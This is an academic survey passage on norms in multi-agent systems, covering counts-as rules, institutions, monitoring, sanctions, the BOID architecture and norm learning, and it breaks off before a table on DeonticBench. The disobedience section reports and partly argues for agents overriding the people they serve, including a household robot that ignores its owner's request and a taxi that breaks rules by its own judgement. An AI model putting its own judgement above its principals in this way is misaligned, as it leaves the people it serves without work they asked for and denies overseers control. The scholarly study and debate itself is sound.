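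Power is different from permission. If Ada's superior has forbidden her to close the road during rush hour and she does it anyway, she has violated an order, but the road is closed and drivers have to wait. The pedestrian may be free to wave his arms, but doing so doesn't close the road. Alechina and colleagues complain that one formal account of these legal concepts leaves it unclear whether an agent can be empowered to do something but forbidden to do it. This does make sense under counts-as rules, because the rules that give Ada's gesture its effect are separate from those that forbid it.

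The separation also makes regulative norms easier to reuse. Suppose $n_1$ refers to a "priority vehicle" instead of a vehicle from the north. At this junction, a signal from the loop counts as a vehicle approaching from the north, which in turn counts as a priority vehicle. If the city replaces the loop with a camera, a programmer rewrites only the link from the sensor to the vehicle. If the city uses the same software at a junction where eastbound traffic has priority, the programmer rewrites only the link from the direction to the priority. The duty to give way to priority vehicles stays the same in both cases. The Situated Artificial Institutions approach of de Brito, Hübner and Boissier represents norms and constitutive rules separately, and uses the current institutional facts to determine which norms are active, violated or fulfilled.

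However, a norm's effect can change even if its text stays the same. If the new camera fails to recognise bicycles, cars no longer have a recorded duty to give way to cyclists, and nobody reading $n_1$ would notice. A city could also narrow the rule deliberately by redefining "priority vehicle". An audit of the norms must therefore include the counts-as rules.

A signal from the loop is only evidence that a vehicle is approaching, and it may be wrong, whereas a valid bid at an auction is a bid because the rules make it one. Treating both as counts-as rules is convenient, but the system then needs a way to correct institutional facts after a sensor error. The counts-as formula may also be too narrow for some constitutive rules. Roversi defends the idea that rules make new activities possible but denies that such rules must have this form.

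### Electronic institutions and organisations

Designers of open systems usually cannot inspect the agents that join. In *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco concludes that designers therefore cannot impose norms as beliefs or goals inside the agents and have to implement them in the platform.

An electronic institution is a platform of this kind. ISLANDER, an early specification tool with a graphical interface, describes an institution through roles and scenes. A role is a standard pattern of behaviour that an agent adopts, and a scene sets out the steps open to each role. In an auction scene, for example, a bidder might be allowed to bid only after the auctioneer has announced a lot. A companion program, AMELI, runs the specification and passes on the agents' messages. It also prevents agents from breaking the institution's norms, which concern only communication.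 Since agents cannot violate them, these norms are closer to physical constraints by the definition used here.

Organisation models such as OperA start from what the group has to achieve. OperA attaches norms to roles, so an agent acquires duties by taking on a role. It also specifies intermediate states, called landmarks, that the organisation should reach. Agents may ignore the organisation's goals, so designers can check whether those goals could still be reached if some members broke the norms. *MOISE*+, another organisation model, describes an organisation's structure, functions and norms separately, and its middleware lets agents change the organisation within certain limits.

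Alechina and colleagues distinguish the "high-level" norms of OperA and *MOISE*+, which describe states to bring about, from the "low-level" norms of ISLANDER and InstAL, which concern particular actions. In 2013 they knew of no system that could express both kinds. A traffic system would probably need both, such as a duty to keep the junction clear and a rule against entering on red.

Roles also reduce repetition. In Oren and colleagues' contracts, a role can have a parent role, and anyone who takes on the child role also takes on the parent's norms. If "taxi driver" is a child of "driver", taxi drivers must give way under $n_1$ without a separate rule.

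### Custard: norms over a database

*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a system that works out the status of norms from ordinary event logs. A designer describes the events that the database records and writes norms that refer to them. A compiler then turns each norm into SQL database queries, one for each stage in the norm's life. Running a query returns every instance of the norm at that stage, such as all the promises that a company has broken.

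They applied Custard to a scenario under consideration at Health Level Seven, a standards body for health information systems. In the scenario, a patient stores health data with an online provider and can allow third parties, such as a health coach, to receive it. The provider promises to authorise anyone the patient has approved within a day. Custard represents this promise as a commitment with the following stages:

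| Stage | When it is reached |
|---|---|
| Created | The patient signs up |
| Detached (now unconditional) | The patient approves a third party and has not revoked the approval |
| Discharged | The provider authorises that party within a day |
| Violated | The promise is detached, but authorisation within a day is no longer possible |
| Expired | The patient's approval can no longer occur |

Suppose the patient signs up on day 0 and approves a coach on day 10. If the provider sends the coach's credentials on day 11, it has kept its promise. If it sends them on day 13, the query for violated commitments returns this instance, and will still return it a year later. Chopra and Singh proved this property, which they call stability. With stability, the violation by the car that cut in would still count after the car left the junction, which is the right result.

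Norms in Custard can refer to one another. For example, once the coach has accessed the data, a prohibition on forwarding it takes effect, and the provider promises the patient that it will declare a third party "out of compliance" if that party violates the prohibition more than twice within a year. The year starts when the patient approves the third party in the English version of this promise, but when the patient signs up in the formal version. The formal rule would therefore cover a coach approved in the eleventh month for only about a month. The error is minor, but it shows that someone has to check a formal norm against its intended meaning.

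The main practical benefit Chopra and Singh demonstrate is less programming. Even simple norms produce SQL queries about ten times as long as the original specification, and writing those queries by hand would be tedious and error-prone. The application was a modelled scenario, not a live health service, so it doesn't show how well patients or providers would cope with the system.

### Commitments between two agents

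A commitment has a debtor, who makes the promise, and a creditor, who receives it. It also has a condition that triggers the promise and a result the debtor promises to bring about. At the junction, car 7 might tell van 3 "if you slow down, I will cross within five seconds". If the van never slows down, the commitment expires. Once it does slow down, the car has to cross in time or it violates the commitment.

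An authority imposes the right-of-way rule on every driver, including those who never agreed to it, whereas car 7 creates its commitment by sending a message. The van's driver could presumably release the car from its promise, but no driver can release another from the speed limit. Commitments therefore suit marketplaces in which strangers make their own arrangements, while rules that protect third parties need an authority. A contract combines the two. Its clauses bind the parties only once they have agreed to it, but they may include duties that apply to everyone in a given role.

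The contrast is not absolute, since a commitment is also a norm in the sense used here. Chopra and Singh treat commitments, prohibitions, authorisations and powers as four types of norm, each of which gives one party a legitimate expectation of another and so makes clear who is accountable to whom. For example, if the coach forwards the patient's data, the coach is accountable to the provider that prohibited it. With an authorisation, the party that grants access is accountable to the coach, because the coach may then expect to receive the data.

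Electronic institutions usually keep one shared record of who has which duties. In a talk summarised in the report on the 2012 Dagstuhl seminar, Chopra argued that applications connecting independent people and companies have no such central record, and that each party keeps its own view of the commitments. These views can differ. If only the van's log shows that the van slowed down, the promise counts as broken in that log but as expired in the car's. Oren and colleagues suggest that a contract could specify whose record decides whether a penalty is due.

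## Preventing violations, punishing them, and agents that decide whether to comply

A log entry that car 7 cut in has no effect on traffic unless somebody acts on it. Regimentation makes violations impossible by design, for example with a barrier that stays down while a van approaches. Enforcement leaves them possible but detects and responds to them, for example with a camera and a fine.

Software platforms differ in which of these they support. AMELI, the electronic-institution program from the previous section, relies entirely on regimentation, and so does S-*MOISE*+, the middleware for *MOISE*+. Alechina and colleagues contrast both with 2OPL, a programming language that lets the designer regiment norms or attach sanctions to them. Its interpreter repeatedly monitors the agents' messages and actions, works out their effects on the shared environment, and then applies the norms and any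 sanctions.

### The case for each

The main advantage of regimentation is certainty. If a platform rejects every forbidden message, the designer doesn't need to monitor agents for violations or predict how they will respond to fines. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) favour agents that can violate norms, but they accept in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that regimentation may be adequate, even provably so, in the situations that a designer's model covers. The proof comes from model checking, which examines the possible behaviours of a modelled system. Certainty matters most when the harm is irreversible, as in a fatal collision, because a fine can't undo it.

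But a proof about a model establishes little about events outside it. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a driverless taxi in a 50 km/h zone with a passenger who needs urgent medical care. A speed limiter would keep the taxi to 50 km/h. They also describe a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way, which a dog with regimented obedience could not do.

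Punishing violations rather than preventing them also lets people protest a mistaken rule by breaking it. In another of their examples, a social media platform bans explicit images and counts female nipples as explicit, so the ban also covers videos that teach women to check themselves for breast cancer. Activists post such images openly and accept the resulting bans to put pressure on the platform to change the rule. An upload filter would prevent this protest by blocking the posts. Slavkovik and colleagues worry that institutions will replace norms with constraints as they move online because constraining people is easier there, and that this can infringe basic rights and make society less safe.

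Barriers can't force agents to carry out duties such as paying. They also block only actions that pass through the platform, so a platform that can refuse a bid still can't stop two bidders from fixing prices by telephone.

A defender of regimentation could answer the emergency argument by adding an override button to the taxi. This works for emergencies that the designer foresees, but somebody then has to check that passengers press the button only in emergencies, which is a form of enforcement.

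### From observation to sanction

Enforcement has four steps: somebody observes an event, classifies it as a violation, attributes it to an agent and imposes a sanction. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys the first step across several disciplines. Who monitors depends on the kind of norm, as this table, adapted from Dastani and colleagues, shows.

| Kind of norm | Who monitors | What a violator risks |
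|---|---|---|
| Legal | institutions and the agents they empower | fines and administrative penalties |
| Social | peers and society at large | stigma and loss of reputation |
| Moral | the individual's own mind | unhappiness and lower self-esteem |

A software monitor can be part of the program it checks or separate from it. In an open system, where designers can't inspect the agents, it usually has to be separate. One common technique turns a norm into a finite state machine, which is a set of states with events that trigger moves between them. For the rule that a car must leave a junction within five seconds, the machine starts in an "undecided" state when the car enters. It moves to "complied" if the car leaves in time and to "violated" if the five seconds run out first. The drawback is that the machine can grow exponentially with the set of formulas it has to check.

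A single central monitor is also a single point of failure, and collecting everybody's data in one place is a security risk. Several cooperating monitors can continue when one breaks down, but they have to exchange messages and may therefore detect violations late. If the agents themselves do the monitoring, their own goals can interfere. For example, a taxi company whose cars report speeding would profit from reporting only its rivals. Dastani and colleagues call this strategic monitoring and list it as an open problem. People sometimes enforce norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, but software agents will do this only if somebody builds them to. Berger and Hevenstone's field study of littering, which the survey describes, found such enforcement among people in three cultural contexts.

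For the second step, Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure that first determines which norms apply and which of them the agent has breached. It then considers the agent's reasons, because different violations call for different responses.

| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | a taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | sanction, and check whether monitoring needs improvement |
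| Justified exception | a taxi speeds with an emergency patient | waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | an activist openly posts a banned image and accepts the ban | sanction, and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter | sanction, and exclude the case from the review of the rule |
| Unintentional | an agent did not know about the norm | milder response, and clearer information |

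Any breach counts as direct unless the evidence supports another category, so a driver who invents a patient still pays the fine. A waived breach also stays on record as a breach, whereas in the defeasible theory of the junction, the officer's permission meant that the driver had violated nothing. Keeping the breach on record seems better for emergencies, because a city can then see how often drivers claim them. However, the proposal is purely conceptual, and Slavkovik and colleagues did not implement it. They assume that the institution makes no mistakes and leave appeals for future work.

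Even when a violation is obvious, the wrong agent can be blamed, because the agent that broke the norm may not be at fault. If a mapping company gives a taxi the wrong speed limit and the taxi speeds as a result, the company is at fault.

Punishing a violation takes time and effort, so agents have a reason to leave it to others. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which norms collapsed unless agents also punished those who failed to punish. Societies can avoid this problem by using a small levy to pay somebody to enforce the rules.

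### Partial monitors

Monitors can rarely observe everything that happens. A monitor is partial if it cannot distinguish between two courses of events, which is a problem when only one of them violates a norm.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h on a one-kilometre road, and sensors record only when each car enters and leaves. Car A drives at a steady 50 and takes 72 seconds. Car B drives the first half at 60, which takes 30 seconds, and the second half at about 43, which takes 42 seconds. Car B has broken the limit, but the sensors record 72 seconds for both cars.

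The designer can obtain more information by adding a sensor at the halfway point. It would show that car B covered the first 500 metres in 30 seconds and must have exceeded 50 km/h. If more sensors are too expensive, the designer can weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it. The weaker norm here is that a car's *average* speed over the kilometre must not exceed 50 km/h. Two sensors are enough to check this, but car B no longer violates the norm. That may be acceptable if the limit is meant to reduce noise, but not if it is meant to protect a school on the first half of the road.

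Some norms are hard to monitor even with complete data, because checking them takes too much computation. In very large systems, designers may have to settle for detecting a violation with a certain probability. Dastani and colleagues also found that most architectures for normative multi-agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract component that nobody had built, which left much of this work theoretical as of 2018.

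### When a violation pays

If detection is uncertain, the size of the sanction has to make up for it. Let $g$ be what an agent gains by breaking a norm, $d$ the probability that it has to pay for the violation, and $f$ the fine. An agent that counts only its own expected gains and losses does better by violating the norm when

$$g > d \times f$$

The probability $d$ that a violation is punished depends on every step from observation to sanction. Suppose a camera records half of all speeding taxis, the software recognises 80% of these as speeding, and it can read the number plate in half of those cases. If every identified taxi pays the fine, then $d = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. With a fine of €100, the expected cost of speeding is €20, so a taxi for which arriving early is worth €25 gains €5 on average by speeding.

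The city can raise the fine above €125, since $25 / 0.2 = 125$. Or it can improve the plate reader so that it succeeds in 75% of cases, which raises $d$ to 0.3 and the expected fine to €30.

Wrong accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance costly too. If $e$ is the probability that the city fines a taxi that kept to the limit, violation pays when

$$g > (d - e) \times f$$

With the better plate reader and $e = 0.06$, the right-hand side is €24, so speeding pays again.

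Very high fines could compensate for poor detection, but they create other problems. Slavkovik and colleagues give the extreme example of executing people for walking on the grass, which would harm the society that the norm is supposed to help. A high fine also makes every wrong accusation more damaging. The owner who speeds to show off his wealth gains more from a larger fine, and no reasonable fine should deter the taxi carrying the emergency patient.

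Fines also have no effect on an agent whose program ignores them. Alechina and colleagues describe N-2APL, a language for programming agents that consider norms, sanctions and deadlines when they choose their plans. Such an agent violates a norm and accepts the sanction if this serves its overall interests, for instance when meeting an obligation would prevent it from achieving an important goal. An extension of the agent language AgentSpeak(L) lets agents adopt obligations and prohibitions but does not take sanctions into account.

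### Obligations as a fourth attitude

N-2APL builds on the belief-desire-intention design from the first section. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world. Desires are conditions it has some reason to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Intentions make an agent's behaviour more stable because it doesn't reconsider every decision whenever something changes.

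This design has no separate place for norms, so a taxi built this way keeps to the speed limit only if the programmer has written the limit into its plans or given it a desire, such as avoiding fines, that leads to the same behaviour. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations as a fourth component to represent the agent's external motives, with desires as its internal ones.

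The four components can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues kept the six in which beliefs come first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. For example, it would plan a long holiday while believing that it can't get time off work. The letters in each name are in order of priority.

| Order | Obligations or desires first? | Place of earlier intentions |
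|---|---|---|
| BIOD | obligations (social) | above both |
| BOID | obligations (social) | between them |
| BODI | obligations (social) | below both |
| BIDO | desires (selfish) | above both |
| BDIO | desires (selfish) | between them |
| BDOI | desires (selfish) | below both |

Agents that put earlier intentions above both obligations and desires are called "simple-minded" or stable. A social agent of this type can still violate an obligation. If it has already planned to attend a conference, it will go even though it ought to visit its mother-in-law that weekend.

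Each component contains rules of the form $a \hookrightarrow w$, meaning "if $a$, then $w$". The agent starts with a set $E$ of observations. A rule is applicable if $a$ is in $E$ and the negation of $w$ is not. The agent applies the highest-ranked applicable rule, adds $w$ to $E$, and returns to its beliefs to see what else follows. When no rule adds anything new, the agent passes the resulting set, called an extension, to a planner.

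In one of the paper's examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a comfortable hotel, but ought not to spend too much. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight, so the agent can stay within budget only by staying in a cheap hotel.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | the flight is expensive | the flight is expensive |
| 2. Intention | go to the conference | go to the conference |
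| 3. Next priority | obligation: don't overspend | desire: a comfortable hotel |
| 4. Outcome | cheap hotel, desire blocked | comfortable hotel |

The published result for the selfish agent omits the obligation "don't overspend". Under the paper's definition it should be included, because nothing in the agent's set contradicts it. The agent would then aim to save money while choosing a hotel that makes this impossible. Adding a belief rule that an expensive flight and a comfortable hotel together cost too much would fix the problem. As with the deadlines in the previous section, a small gap in the rules changes the program's conclusions.

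Agents also need to work out the consequences of a choice before making it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. If Al does not intend to do Bob's task, he has a duty to tell Bob. This contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't apply until Al decides against Bob's task, but it may affect that decision, because failing to tell Bob could damage Al's standing more than failing to do a trivial task. The full version of BOID therefore computes several complete extensions and then selects one, instead of settling each conflict as it comes up.

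BOID's main weakness is that it ranks whole categories. A social agent puts a minor parking rule above a strong desire to get an injured passenger to hospital, unless the designer has also entered the rescue as an obligation. A selfish agent drops any duty that conflicts with any desire. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to individual rules as a possible solution, but leave it to later research. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) returned to the design in *BOID*, aiming to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting and prioritising goals.

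### Accepting a norm and following it

BOID takes its list of obligations as given. This matters in an open system, because any agent can send a message claiming that something is a norm. *Deliberative Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) describes agents that can communicate norms, adopt them and use them as "meta-goals", which are goals about the agent's own reasoning. For example, a speed limit influences which plans a taxi considers and selects for reaching its destination.

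A deliberative normative agent first decides whether to accept a norm and later, when the norm applies, whether to follow it. Suppose the city tells a taxi that the speed limit is 50, and a rival company tells it that only the rival's cars may wait at the station. The taxi accepts the city's norm because the city has authority over the road. It rejects the rival's norm, so it never has to decide whether to follow it. That evening the taxi carries an emergency patient and drives at 70. It has violated a norm that it accepts, so it can still expect a fine, give its reasons and return to 50 after the trip.

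The speed limit binds a taxi even if the taxi has rejected it, and the city's camera can still catch it speeding. Acceptance affects how the taxi behaves when nobody is watching. If it slows down only for cameras, its compliance depends entirely on $d$ and $f$.

Designers have proposed several ways to make the second decision. Criado Pacheco gives her agents separate components for acquiring norms and for complying with them, and bases their willingness to comply on interests, expectations and emotions. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a theory of reasons by the philosopher Chris Tucker. The agent compares two options at a time and gives each reason two weights. The justifying weight $JW(a \parallel b)$ measures how strongly the reasons support choosing $a$ rather than $b$. The requiring weight $RW(a \parallel b)$ measures how strongly they count against choosing $b$ instead. Then

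$$a \text{ is acceptable against } b \text{ if } JW(a \parallel b) \geq RW(b \parallel a)$$

$$a \text{ is required against } b \text{ if } RW(a \parallel b) > JW(b \parallel a)$$

They apply this to an activist who can obey the ban on explicit images or break it in open protest. Public health, the prospect of reform and integrity give protest a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5. Avoiding a ban from the platform and preserving general compliance give obedience a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obedience (3), and it is required because its requiring weight (5) is more than the justifying weight of obedience (4).

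If the justifying weight of avoiding a ban rises by one point, obedience has a justifying weight of 5, and protest is no longer required but still acceptable. With two weights, a sanction can make obedience reasonable without making protest unreasonable, which a single score would not show. But Slavkovik and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and such a small change would be hard to justify in practice.

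### Is an agent that can disobey defective?

Broersen and colleagues respond to the objection that computer programs already represent ideal behaviour, so they must never violate the rules, just as they must never fail. On this view, a taxi that can decide to speed has a bug. Following Frank Dignum, they reply that agents are autonomous and can therefore violate obligations. They add that an agent facing conflicting norms has to drop at least one of them.

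The first part of this answer won't persuade someone who thinks the designer should have given the agent less autonomy. The second part is harder to dismiss, because a program that is never allowed to break a rule can't resolve a conflict between two rules unless its designer ranked them in advance.

The definition of a norm used so far is not neutral on whether to prevent violations, since it excludes rules that nobody can break. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot for the same position and compare unbreakable rules to those of a game, where a player can only comply or not take part. They also mention Kant's view that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the sake of the law, but concede that moral worth may not matter for machines and that it may be enough for them to conform to the law.

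This concession seems right, and it weakens the argument from definitions. Pedestrians don't want to be hit by a taxi, whether or not it had a choice, so a city may still prefer speed limiters even if they are not norms.

Unforeseen situations are a better argument for agents that can disobey. Bench-Capon and Modgil draw on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who saw norms as summaries of earlier moral thinking that save people from working everything out again. When a norm doesn't fit a case, the agent has to return to the values behind the norm, and its conclusion can become an exception in later cases. A limiter can't do this, and a list of exceptions covers only cases that someone has already thought of.

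An agent that can disobey will sometimes use that power badly. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a household robot that ignores its owner's request for a third beer and goes to recharge instead, partly because the owner may be too drunk to notice. They classify this as direct disobedience with no justification. The guide dog and this robot can both disobey, so the ability alone doesn't make an agent safer. Safety depends on how well the agent judges when to disobey and whether anybody checks afterwards.

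The dispute is therefore partly about how far designers can trust an agent's judgement compared with their own foresight. The answer can differ between norms in the same system. A taxi could be absolutely blocked from driving into a pedestrian area at speed but still be free to exceed 50 on an empty road with a patient on board. Bench-Capon and Modgil's agents would decide whether to speed by ranking values such as life and obedience to the law. Bench-Capon and Modgil require that ranking to be acceptable, so the designer still has to decide in advance which values come first, even if the agent chooses its own actions on the road.

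## Unwritten norms and how agents learn them

A designer can copy the speed limit into a taxi's program because it is written down, but nobody has written down how smoothly a driver should brake or when honking is rude. A taxi can learn such norms only from what people do, how they react to one another and what they write.

### Conventions and social norms

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that everyone wants to follow as long as everyone else does. Driving on the right, for example, would need little enforcement, since a driver who switches to the left alone mainly endangers himself. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) contrasts conventions with "essential" norms, which apply where an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. The norm against littering is essential in this sense, because carrying rubbish home is a nuisance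 and mostly benefits other people.

A social norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce informally, for instance by frowning at someone who breaks it. Social scientists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people think one ought to do. The two often coincide, as in a formal meeting, where most people sit quietly and disapprove of anyone who chats.

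In *Simulation and NorMAS*, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues describe an informal norm on Gnutella, a file-sharing network, that anyone who downloads a file should make it available to others. They cite a study by Adar and Huberman in which 70% of users shared nothing. A program that copied the majority would have missed this norm and learned to download files without sharing any.

### A common offence in the data

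Some of the methods that Alcaraz reviews in his thesis add a behaviour to a list of potential norms once they have observed it often enough, so they can list a common violation. Suppose a data set covers 1,000 cars on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, and 700 of them drive at 52 to 56 km/h. With a threshold of 60%, such a method would list "drive at 52 to 56 km/h" as a potential norm. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because most drivers really do speed slightly.

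Reactions are better evidence. Suppose the data set also records when other drivers use their horns:

| Behaviour | Cars | Cars that another driver honked at |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | 45 | 36 (80%) |
| Driving at 52 to 56 | 700 | 7 (1%) |

These figures suggest a norm against cutting in, but not a norm in favour of driving at 54 km/h. They also don't reveal the speed limit, since hardly anyone objects to slight speeding. If drivers honked at cars that kept to the 50 km/h limit, a program would learn a social norm that conflicts with the law.

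Balke and colleagues point out that a regularity in behavior may reflect only the agents' own goals. They treat negative emotions and explicit sanctions as signs of a norm, but want several independent signs because an agent may also punish others for selfish reasons. For example, a driver may honk just because they are late for work. The traffic code is a much more reliable source for the speed limit. Varys and colleagues use learned norms only to choose among actions that the law allows.

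### How a convention emerges

Researchers often study conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, by simulating agents that have a few possible actions and learn from one another. The small simulation below uses invented numbers.

A very large population of drivers lives on an island without traffic laws. At first, 55% drive on the right and 45% on the left. In each round, every driver meets three others chosen at random. Two drivers pass smoothly if they both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they have to stop. Each driver then adopts the side that would have worked in most of those encounters.

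If $x$ is the share of drivers on the right, the share in the next round is the probability that at least two out of three random drivers are on the right:

$$x' = x^3 + 3x^2(1-x)$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right | 55% | 57% | 61% | 66% | 74% | 83% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

Almost everyone drives on the right within eight rounds, although nobody planned it and neither side is better. If 45% had started on the right, almost everyone would have ended up on the left. The formula predicts no change from an even split, but in a finite population a few chance encounters would eventually shift it toward one side.

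Agreement is easy here because drivers meet at random. Balke and colleagues note that on a real network, agents with very many connections can help a norm spread or obstruct it. If drivers mostly met their neighbours, different districts might settle on different sides of the road, at least for a while.

The studies they cite count a norm as having emerged once a set share of the population follows it, with thresholds ranging from 35% to 100%. On the island, a 35% threshold would count both sides as norms before the first round. They also require most agents to recognise that the norm is widespread, which would presumably prevent this.

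Drivers in the simulation wouldn't learn to give way unless others punished cutting in. Cutting in saves time, and these drivers adopt whatever works best for them.

### The life of a norm

*Modelling norm dynamics in multi-agent systems* traces the earliest model of a norm's life cycle to research on international relations. Savarimuthu and Cranefield proposed the first such model in AI at the 2009 Dagstuhl workshop. The version that Balke and colleagues describe has five phases: creation, identification, spreading, enforcement and emergence.

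A norm may come from a system's designer, from a leader or from a "norm entrepreneur", someone who thinks a new norm would benefit society. Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, was the entrepreneur behind the norm of treating wounded soldiers as neutral. Norms can also grow out of repeated interaction, and agents then have to identify them by observation.

Norms spread from parents to children, from leaders to followers and between peers. Punishment helps norms spread, because onlookers learn what the offender did wrong. Individual agents may adopt a norm long before it is common enough to count as having emerged. A convention can later become law, as driving on the right has in many countries.

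Adoption of a norm falls when it no longer serves its purpose, when rewards and sanctions become too weak, or when a better norm replaces it. A self-driving taxi trained on ten-year-old recordings may therefore follow norms that people have dropped. To avoid this, some of the methods in Alcaraz's review update their estimates as new observations arrive, without starting again.

### Learning norms from behaviour

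Most of the techniques below were in use well before 2025. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: it takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes that behaviour the best choice.

In the junction example from the first section, waiting two steps for the north-south vehicle had a return of 6.2 and cutting in had a return of 10. Suppose that real drivers wait. Their reward must then contain something else, such as a penalty $p$ for cutting in, and it has to be large enough to make waiting the better choice:

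$$10 - p < 6.2, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 3.8$$

The program can now train a taxi with this penalty. But any penalty above 3.8 would explain the data equally well, and so would a reward for waiting. Inverse reinforcement learning also copies common offences. If most drivers drive at 54, it will find a reward function that favours 54.

A classifier can avoid that mistake. People label descriptions of acts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model learns to predict the label for new acts. A learning agent can then lose reward whenever the model classifies its action as unacceptable. The labels record judgements rather than how common an act is, so people can mark driving at 54 as wrong even if most drivers do it. The results depend on who does the labelling.

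Rule mining searches records for events that regularly occur together. In the horn data, the rule "if a car cuts in, another driver honks" holds in 36 of 45 cases, which makes cutting in a candidate for a prohibition. Alcaraz reports that Savarimuthu and colleagues used association rules of this kind to find obligations, and a related algorithm to find prohibitions.

Cranefield and colleagues, whose work he also reviews, instead compare the odds that a particular norm exists with the odds that there is no norm. Suppose drivers would wait 90% of the time under a norm of giving way and 50% of the time without one. A program sees nine cars wait and one cut in. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

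$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^9 \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 40$$

If the program started with even odds, the odds should now be about 40 to 1 in favour of the norm. This method handles occasional violations well, but its result depends on the assumption that drivers would wait 50% of the time without a norm. If they would wait 90% of the time anyway, to avoid a crash, the same observations are no evidence of a norm.

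Alcaraz's review covers 35 methods from about fifteen years, in which agents learn norms by watching others, by trial and error or by asking. Watching is safe, but an agent can miss a prohibition that nobody breaks, because it never sees a violation or a reaction to one. An agent using trial and error finds such prohibitions by breaking them, which is unacceptable if it drives a taxi and the norm protects pedestrians. Asking is fairly safe, but agents that can ask are hard to build. It is also difficult to tell group norms from personal habits, and Alcaraz advises designers whose agents learn from people to avoid methods that can't do this.

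### Learning norms from text

Contracts and laws are relatively easy sources of norms because they have a standard structure and use recognisable words for duties and permissions. Ordinary conversation is harder. Avery and colleagues built Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from the discussions in bug reports on open-source software. Alcaraz reports a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.73, so the tool found about three quarters of the norms, and about a quarter of its findings were wrong. None of the 35 methods used audio or video, although people express much of their disapproval through tone of voice or gesture.

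### Learning the exceptions

ARIA, Alcaraz's algorithm for extracting exceptions from past decisions, starts after another method has found a norm. It needs a table of cases, each with a list of facts and the decision.

ARIA turns every possible fact, such as "the pedestrians crossed legally", into an argument, and adds one argument for the decision. It then builds a graph of attacks between these arguments, changing one attack at a time. For each case, ARIA keeps only the arguments that match the facts and checks whether the argument for the decision survives the attacks. ARIA ranks graphs with fewer wrong predictions higher and breaks ties in favor of the graph with fewer attacks.

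ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy on six standard data sets, compared with about 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The data sets covered votes in Congress, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, but none was about norms. ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data, where it scored 79.3% against 57.8%. On the other five data sets, the support vector machine averaged about 95.9% and ARIA about 93.9%. ARIA's main advantage is therefore that people can read its graphs.

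Alcaraz also tested ARIA on 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The graph matched 98.4% of the choices in the test data. In one scenario, the car can save two people who crossed legally or five who crossed illegally. The graph favours the two, and the explanation is that they crossed legally and that both groups contain the same number of children. This is a readable account of what people chose, but it doesn't show whether they chose well.

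### Testing language models on norms

Language models are trained on a huge amount of text about how people ought to behave, so they are an obvious shortcut to giving agents unwritten norms. Before relying on one, a designer would want to know whether it draws correct conclusions from norms.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 short problems about obligation and permission. For each one, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o answered 84.2% correctly without examples and 97.0% after seeing an example of each type of inference.

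Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 56.7% of cases, although it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording may explain some of this inconsistency, because some of the problems expressed permission as "you can choose to". In one of these, GPT-4o denied that someone who has to look after their health can choose to do so, and many people would agree.

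The expected answers also depend on a choice of logic. Standard deontic logic accepts Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it", but Ozeki and colleagues marked it as invalid. GPT-4o gave their answer in 40% of these cases without examples and in all of them when given examples, which included the letter case itself. A designer would have to decide which answer is right before using such a score.

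The selection task, a puzzle from psychology, tests whether a model knows what could violate a norm. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to obligations. In one problem, a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and the model chooses which of four cards to check: sunny, rainy, guard unlocking the door and guard leaving. Only "sunny" and "guard leaving" could reveal a violation. Three of nine models chose correctly, including gpt-oss-120b, while Llama 3.3 70B chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door". The paper presents this problem as an example of errors, so it isn't a fair sample of the models' ability.

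Real rules are much longer and have many exceptions. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or translates both into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which computes the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest tax calculations and baggage fees.

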